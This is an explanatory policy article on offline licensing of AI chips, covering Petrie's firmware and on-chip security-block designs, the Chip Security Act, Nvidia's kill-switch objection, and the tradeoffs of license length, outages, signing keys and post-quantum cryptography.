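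None of these steps requires the chip to contact a server. An owner whose data center has no internet connection could collect the chips' IDs, email them to the regulator and carry the licenses in on a storage device. The chip can hold several licenses at once, so a short outage at the regulator need not interrupt it. This makes the design closer to Microsoft's 180-day activation than to SimCity, but it is stricter in one way, because switching off the chip discards whatever remains of the license in use.

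The regulator, not the chipmaker, would decide who gets licenses. Petrie reasons that a chipmaker might approve a dubious customer to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. The chipmaker could still distribute the approved files from its existing servers, which would save the regulator work. Owners would then want another way to get the files in case those servers failed.

Chips that companies already own could receive the same firmware. A government might order the update, or chipmakers might make it a condition of the warranty. For the owner, this would resemble Capcom's late change to the DRM in Resident Evil 4. But Capcom's customers lost only some performance, whereas a data center that had bought its chips outright would need a regulator's continuing approval to run them.

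### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware offers only limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. Petrie's 2025 design therefore moves the license check into the circuits of new chips and includes thousands of copies of it. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but essential function, such as addition or data routing. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

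Each block begins by generating a nonce, here a random 128-bit number. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs a reply for each nonce. Each block checks the signature on its reply and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip no longer computes correctly. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

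The locks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these circuits would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022.

The nonce makes this design more dependent on the authority than the firmware version is. A regulator can sign a firmware license months ahead, because it needs only the chip's ID and the next license ID. But nobody can sign a reply to a nonce until the block generates it, so every start requires a fresh exchange. The authority must also produce far more signatures. In a calculation about nonces, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That is 2 billion signed replies a day, or about 23,000 a second. A million chips that each used one firmware license a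 week would need fewer than two a second.

Each of a chip's thousands of locks could also malfunction and stop legitimate use. Petrie lists protecting legitimate use among the design's security goals, but that would require very reliable blocks. Suppose each block has a one in a million chance of failing during the chip's life, and any failed block makes the chip unusable. With 10,000 blocks, about 1% of chips would fail. If the chance were one in 100,000, nearly 10% would. Chipmakers already cope with defects by building in spare circuits and disabling faulty ones, and they could do the same here, but a smuggler would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

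False alarms are another risk. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that detects signs of interference may discard its remaining allowance. This is much milder than destroying the chip, because a new license makes the chip work again, but after a false alarm an honest owner would be locked out until that license arrived.

The two designs also store the public key differently. Petrie would wire it permanently into each block so that nobody could replace it, by mistake or on purpose. If the authority were abolished, its successor would need the old private key to license chips already in use. The other design keeps the public key in firmware, so the chipmaker could replace it with an update, as long as the company still existed.

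### No known product

Both designs exist on paper, but no chipmaker seems to have announced a chip that uses either one, and there is no sign of a public trial. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a first firmware version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, so that existing chips could have licensing within a year. That year has passed, and the estimate may have been too optimistic, or no chipmaker may have tried. Petrie had to rely on public documents, which suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features but don't show how much protected memory it could spare for recording used licenses.

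The nearest precedent Petrie mentions is a restriction Nvidia put on some of its graphics cards in 2021 to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. It shows that a chipmaker can deliberately limit hardware it sells. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler in one way, because it wouldn't have to recognize a particular kind of work, as the mining restriction did. But those cards never needed a new license, so nobody gained experience from them in running a licensing authority that millions of chips depend on.

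Supporters of the idea also treat it as unfinished. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, say governments may want offline licensing in the future if the risks justify it. Their open problems include protection against physical tampering by a hostile state, the privacy of chip owners, cost, and the time needed for large-scale production. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want the pause button built soon, concede that some mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready for use.

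### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in) and should never have them. He argued that a switch built into hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device designed to give officials access to private calls, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. He also rejected the comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

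Nvidia had a commercial reason to speak up. Chinese officials had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China. The summons helps explain why Nvidia made its argument so emphatically, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Supporters of chip security legislation replied that they wanted a way to verify where chips are, not a switch to turn them off. This defends the legislation but not offline licensing, which is meant to turn chips off.

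A better defense of licensing is that Petrie's designs differ from the switch Reber describes. They are public rather than hidden. The regulator has no remote access to the chip, and Petrie expects owners to prefer occasional paperwork to a system that lets officials monitor and control their hardware. The chip also has no stop command for a hacker to send, and someone who stole the authority's signing key could only use it to approve more chips.

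Reber's objection still has force as an argument about availability. Someone who took a chip authority offline for long enough could stop every chip that relied on it, much as the 2010 attack on Ubisoft's login servers stopped customers from starting their games. Reber is also right that owners would have no say, since a licensing scheme that let them opt out would let smugglers opt out too. Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how often the authority would fail and how much warning owners would have. Nvidia's post gives no estimate of either.

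### The Chip Security Act

This argument centers on the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, as far as feasible techniques allow. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site.

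Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, says the department could choose among inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips themselves. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before regularly scheduled inspections, and would prefer inspections at random times.

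A location signal can work by timing how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a trusted server's message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometers away. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner will sometimes fail the test. As the act's supporters describe it, the chip would then fail open, meaning it would keep working while someone investigated.

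Refusing a new license to any chip that failed its location check would take only one more step, and it would make the chip fail closed. Tegmark and Omohundro list "geofenced" AI, which works only in permitted places, among the uses of their hardware. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and cosponsor of the act, said in May 2025 that he also wanted rules to keep chips from starting up without a proper export license. Nvidia therefore had some reason to fear that tracking would lead to a kill switch. But the passages Rehman quotes require only a way to detect diversion, and supporters of the act have good reason to say that it doesn't order chipmakers to build a kill switch.

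In public, chipmakers have questioned whether even tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require the tool for customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing.

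By then the act was close to a vote as part of the annual defense bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the act and two other export-control measures to that bill. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

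The act's chances looked good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group that favors AI safeguards was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. As of December 5, 2026, the act was not law, and congressional leaders had not released the defense bill's final text.

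## How long a device should run without its authority

A government that adopted offline licensing would have to decide how long each license lasts. A long license protects honest owners if the licensing authority breaks down, but it delays the authority's attempts to stop a chip. Both effects depend on how much time is left on the license when the authority stops renewing it, because the chip cannot distinguish a breakdown from a refusal to renew.

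### One number for outages and stops

Suppose every license lasts 72 hours and each chip replaces its license every 24 hours. A chip that has just renewed has 72 hours left, and one that is about to renew has 48. If renewals fall evenly over the day, the average time left is 60 hours.

A 24-hour outage at the authority therefore halts nothing. Chips begin to halt after 48 hours, half of them have halted after 60, and the last one halts at 72. For a license of length L that a chip renews at intervals of R, an outage of length D between L − R and L gives

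share of chips halted = (D − (L − R)) / R.

The same formula applies if the authority stops issuing licenses on purpose. No chips shut off for the first two days, half are off after 60 hours, and the authority has to wait 72 hours to be sure that all of them are off. It cannot speed this up, because the chips already hold their licenses.

| License lasts | Chip renews every | Longest outage that halts nothing | Longest wait for a deliberate stop | Renewals per chip in 30 days |
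|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 60 |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 30 |
| 72 hours | 1 hour | 71 hours | 72 hours | 720 |
| 14 days | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | About 4 |
| 180 days | 7 days | 173 days | 180 days | About 4 |

Renewing a license more often protects owners from outages without delaying a deliberate shutdown. A chip that renews its 72-hour license every hour instead of every day can run up to 23 hours longer during an outage, but the authority has to handle 24 times as many requests.

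The wait is harder to predict if the chip measures work instead of time. In the 2025 design by Petrie, the allowance falls with each operation, so an owner could leave a chip idle for a month and then use what remained. The authority would still limit how much computing the owner could do, but it would need a secure clock inside the chip to limit when the owner could do it.

Three days is short compared with a large training run, since a 90-day run would get only about 3% further before it stopped. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also considers emergencies, such as a large AI-enabled cyberattack, in which three days would be far too long. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives another reason for short licenses. An authority could make owners install new rules by issuing licenses that work only with a specified version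 of the rules or a later one. Owners could put off the new rules until their current license expired, so shorter licenses would limit the delay.

In an emergency, though, an authority that knows where the chips are can cut their power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data center would harm any other important computing inside it, and recommends keeping that computing separate from the AI chips. Operators could also unplug only the AI chips while cameras or inspectors confirmed it.

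Licenses are most useful for disabling chips that officials can't find or reach. The exact length of the license matters less for smuggled chips, because they are a bad purchase whether they work for three days or two weeks. Short licenses make more sense against a government that openly refuses to let inspectors in.

The time a device can run without its authority can also differ between owners. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* lets the regulator choose how many licenses each chip gets. A hospital group with a long record of passing inspections could get enough for a month, while a new reseller in a country known for smuggling could get enough for three days.

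### Spare licenses

An owner can also lengthen the wait by saving licenses, since a chip with Petrie's 2024 firmware could store several. In the 72-hour example, one spare license raises the time left from 48–72 hours to 120–144 hours. The chip can then keep running through a five-day outage, but the authority may have to wait six days to stop it.

*Near-Term Enforcement* lists stockpiling as a weakness, since an owner who expected a halt could save up licenses beforehand. Before issuing more licenses, the regulator could require a report, signed by the chip, showing that it had used its earlier ones. This could limit each chip to one spare, for example. But if a chip failed to produce the report, even an honest owner would get no new license.

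Petrie's 2025 design prevents owners from saving license files, because each license works only with the nonce the chip has generated. However, a new license adds to the allowance already on the chip. A chip that received 72 hours every day and used 24 would gain 48 hours a day, and after a month it could run for two months without the authority. To keep the limit at 72 hours, the authority would have to replace only the hours the chip had used.

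### When the power comes back

A power cut removes the grace period in Petrie's 2025 design, because every block's allowance is zero when the chip starts up. A chip with 70 hours left that loses power for a second has to get new licenses before it can work again. If the authority is down, the chip can't work until the authority returns.

This would cause trouble even without a large power cut. If 1% of chips restart each day for repairs or new software, a 48-hour outage, which should halt nothing, would leave about 2% of chips unable to work. A large training run can stall when one of its thousands of chips stops, so its operator would need spare chips that were already running.

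A mass restart would put a much heavier load on the authority. On Petrie's figures, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each normally need about 23,000 licenses a second. If every chip restarted within ten minutes, the authority would have to issue a billion licenses in that time. That is about 1.7 million a second, or 72 times the normal load. An authority with twice its normal capacity would need six hours to issue them all.

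A million chips spread across many sites are unlikely to lose power at the same time, but all the chips at one large site might. If 100,000 chips restarted together while the rest renewed as usual, the same authority would need a little over an hour to process their requests. The surge would resemble the one at SimCity's launch, except that nobody would know the date in advance.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had a similar failure in October 2025. According to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a management system keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. A database fault blocked these renewals from 11:48 p.m. on October 19, and leases gradually expired. When the database recovered at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive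 collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and had every lease back by 5:28 a.m., after a three-hour recovery that outlasted the database fault.

When a server's lease expired, customers' programs already running on it continued, but new ones could not start. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working when its license ran out.

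An authority could prepare by giving each site a time slot for restarting and prioritizing the chips with the least time left. It could also sign one message for a whole chip instead of one per block, which would cut the peak from 1.7 million signatures a second to about 1,700. Each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that the message covered its own nonce.

Another of Petrie's block designs could restore the grace period after a power cut. It builds each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licenses the block has used, so the authority could predict the next nonce and sign a license for it early. The owner could keep that license on a disk for emergencies. This would make stockpiling possible again, but the authority would decide how many licenses to sign in advance.

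### Broken connections and lost keys

Petrie suggests delivering licenses by satellite or on a storage device if the network fails, and making them last for days to allow time for delivery. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), owners of offline machines would also renew by physical delivery. Petrie estimates that sending nonces takes about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, so the nonces from 10,000 chips would fit easily on a memory stick.

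With nonces, though, the courier has to travel both ways. If each trip takes a day, the chips need at least two days left when the courier sets out. A chip that restarted in the meantime would probably generate new nonces, which would make the replies useless. Couriers and satellites can't help if the authority has stopped signing.

The authority could stop signing for good if it lost its private key. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. But each backup gives thieves another target. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft over the life of the chips. With three copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance that someone steals at least one is about 3%. If the authority instead splits the key into three parts, any two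 of which are enough to sign, the chances of losing the key and of having it stolen are each about 0.03%.

Someone who stole the key could only license more chips, whereas losing the key would eventually stop everyone's chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, which would also limit the damage from a loss.

### How many signatures a license needs

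Several organizations could share the power to sign. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents with signed licenses, argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licenses that must be signed by any one government in a group, by a majority or by all of them. The table shows the effect of each rule for three signers, each available 99% of the time and failing independently.

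| Signatures needed | Licenses available | Downtime per year | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9999% | 32 seconds | Three | One |
| Any two | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | Two | Two |
| All three | 97.0% | 260 hours | One | Three |

Requiring any two of three signers is a good compromise, since no single signer can stop the chips and no single stolen key can license them. Even the 260 hours in the last row might do little harm if the outages were short, because a 72-hour license that the chip renews daily covers any outage of up to 48 hours. A signer that disappears for weeks is much more dangerous, and if all three must sign, its absence stops every chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question and says that no prototype of such shared control exists.

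Real signers might not fail independently either. When its database failed in 2025, AWS was running three copies of the program that installed the database's list of server addresses, each in a different group of data centers. One slow copy installed an outdated list, and another then deleted that list because it was old, which left the database with no address. Having three copies did not help because both of these worked on the same record. Three governments' signing services could also fail together if they used the same software or cloud provider.

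Some proposals deliberately give each signer a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing. The blocs would seldom use this power, but having it would help countries that had fallen behind negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology. Under such a rule, a technical failure in one bloc would look like a veto to the others, possibly during a crisis.

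### Slowing down instead of halting

A chip could also slow down when its license expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which unlicensed chips fall to 1% of their performance, and O'Gara and colleagues mention reduced capacity as an alternative to shutting down.

At 1% of normal speed, an answer that usually takes two seconds would take more than three minutes, so most services would be unusable. Operators could still save their work and shut down in an orderly way. A 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. However, somebody with 100,000 smuggled chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed.

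A gentler slowdown would help honest users more, but it would also help smugglers. If chips ran at half speed for the first week after expiry, operators would get an unmistakable warning and could keep their most important services running. Every owner, including those the authority wanted to stop, would also get the equivalent of three and a half more days at full speed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips could allow a basic set of safe actions even without a license. This would suit a hospital much better than a chip running at 1%. But the chip would have to recognize which actions were safe, a task that Petrie's simpler on-off designs avoid.

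A minimum level of service built into the chip works no matter why the license is missing. By contrast, AWS had designed its customer support site to skip an account check only if the check failed to respond. During the 2025 disruption, the check returned wrong answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Releasing the chips when an authority closes

An authority that closed permanently would need a way to release the chips that depended on it. With Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker could send an update that removed the check, if the company still existed. The regulator could also sign enough licenses in advance to last the rest of each chip's life, if the chip had room to record them.

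The 2025 design is harder to release from its authority. A very large allowance would last only until the next restart, when the chip would need a reply to a new nonce. The authority could publish its private key so that owners could sign their own licenses, but this would be irreversible and would also free every smuggled chip that used the same key. If each batch had its own key, the authority could release old chips and keep control of newer ones.

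Someone would have to prepare the release while the authority still had money and staff. Ubisoft's 2010 promise of offline patches did not help owners of The Crew. An authority could give the key to an escrow agent, an independent party instructed to publish it under stated conditions. But the agent could end the scheme by publishing too early, or leave the chips useless by never publishing.

### Keys that nobody can replace

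On December 5, 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had discovered flaws in cryptography used to secure the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are mathematical rather than software bugs. The companies named no algorithm and said the public faced no immediate threat. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

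The announcement matters for offline licensing because Petrie's 2025 design would permanently wire the authority's public key into every block. The main version uses ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. It is unclear from the announcement whether ECDSA is among the weakened algorithms, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it anyway. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to replacing algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers.

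Websites can switch to quantum-resistant encryption through software, but a chip with a fixed key and algorithm cannot. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency told operators on December 2 to deal with equipment they could not patch. Chips with fixed keys would be in that category. The agency also stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chips designed in 2027 could therefore still be working in the mid-2030s, well after the 2030 deadline for US federal agencies to complete the switch.

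If somebody broke the signature algorithm, they could work out the private key from the public one and license any chip. Honest owners might not notice at first, because the authority's own licenses would remain valid. Owners would risk losing the use of their chips only if the authority stopped using the broken algorithm, because the chips would accept no other. The authority would do better to keep signing, since refusing licenses would no longer stop anyone who could forge them.

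Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different algorithms. Some should be quantum-resistant, and ideally some would use no cryptography at all. A forger who broke one algorithm would unlock only some of the blocks. But a legitimate owner needs licenses for every kind, so the authority must look after more keys. If each of four keys has a 0.1% chance of permanent loss, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.4%.

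Hardwiring a single post-quantum algorithm would leave the same problem. Otto reports that Anthropic had just published separate research weakening the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards. The method does not break ML-DSA in practice, but Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

A chain of certificates like Mozilla's could partly solve this problem. The chip could trust a fixed root key, which the authority would keep offline and use only to approve working keys. The authority could then replace a lost working key without changing the chips. Withdrawing a stolen key would be harder, because a block without a clock or permanent memory could not tell an old key from the current one. If someone broke the root key's algorithm, the chips would have no safe way to accept a new one.

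### How far the DRM comparison goes

Music and game sellers used license checks to prevent copying, and customers lost their purchases as a side effect when the servers closed. One of the main purposes of licensing AI chips is to be able to stop them. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make dangerous AI development physically impractical as well as illegal. A store that closes can remove its DRM and lose very little, but if a chip authority lifted its restrictions whenever it had trouble, attackers would have a reason to cause trouble.

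AI chips also have different owners. MSN Music sold songs to the general public, and many customers probably never read the email about the shutdown. Most AI chips belong to large companies, which can renew licenses automatically, watch expiry dates and rehearse an outage. This should prevent many of the failures that caught individuals by surprise, but not all of them, since Mozilla, Google and Denuvo also employed professionals, and AWS had no procedure for the backlog it faced in 2025. An authority could also be slow without being down, as Apple's server was in 2020, so chips should start trying to renew long before their licenses expire.

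A state will probably last longer than a music store, but its policies may not. Ansari mentions a US executive order from October 2023 that required companies to report very large training runs. A new order revoked it in January 2025. A reporting duty can lapse, but a chip that needs a license will still need one after the law changes. The legislature would have to fund the authority until the last chip was retired, or order that the chips be released from the license requirement.

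A failure would also harm people who had never bought a chip. When Ubisoft's servers went down, its customers lost an evening's play. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attacks on the mechanisms could cause serious disruption if AI runs essential services. An accidental halt could also seriously disrupt a hospital or telephone network that relied on AI. Operators could put essential work on separate chips with longer licenses, but anyone planning a forbidden training run would then try to get those chips.

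The greatest difference may be political. Ubisoft closed The Crew for everyone and had no reason to single out players in one country. A government could refuse licenses to a particular country or company during a trade dispute, even while every server was working. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable, and notes that proposals to divide the power among several countries still lack a detailed design.

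Longer licenses only delay such a refusal, but the delay gives an owner time to challenge it. Microsoft reversed its MSN Music decision 57 days after announcing it, while customers could still get new keys. Under a 72-hour license, an owner who received no warning would have at most three days to persuade a court or another government to step in. An authority could give owners more time by continuing to license their chips during an appeal, except in a declared emergency. It would then have to let some chips it distrusted run for months.
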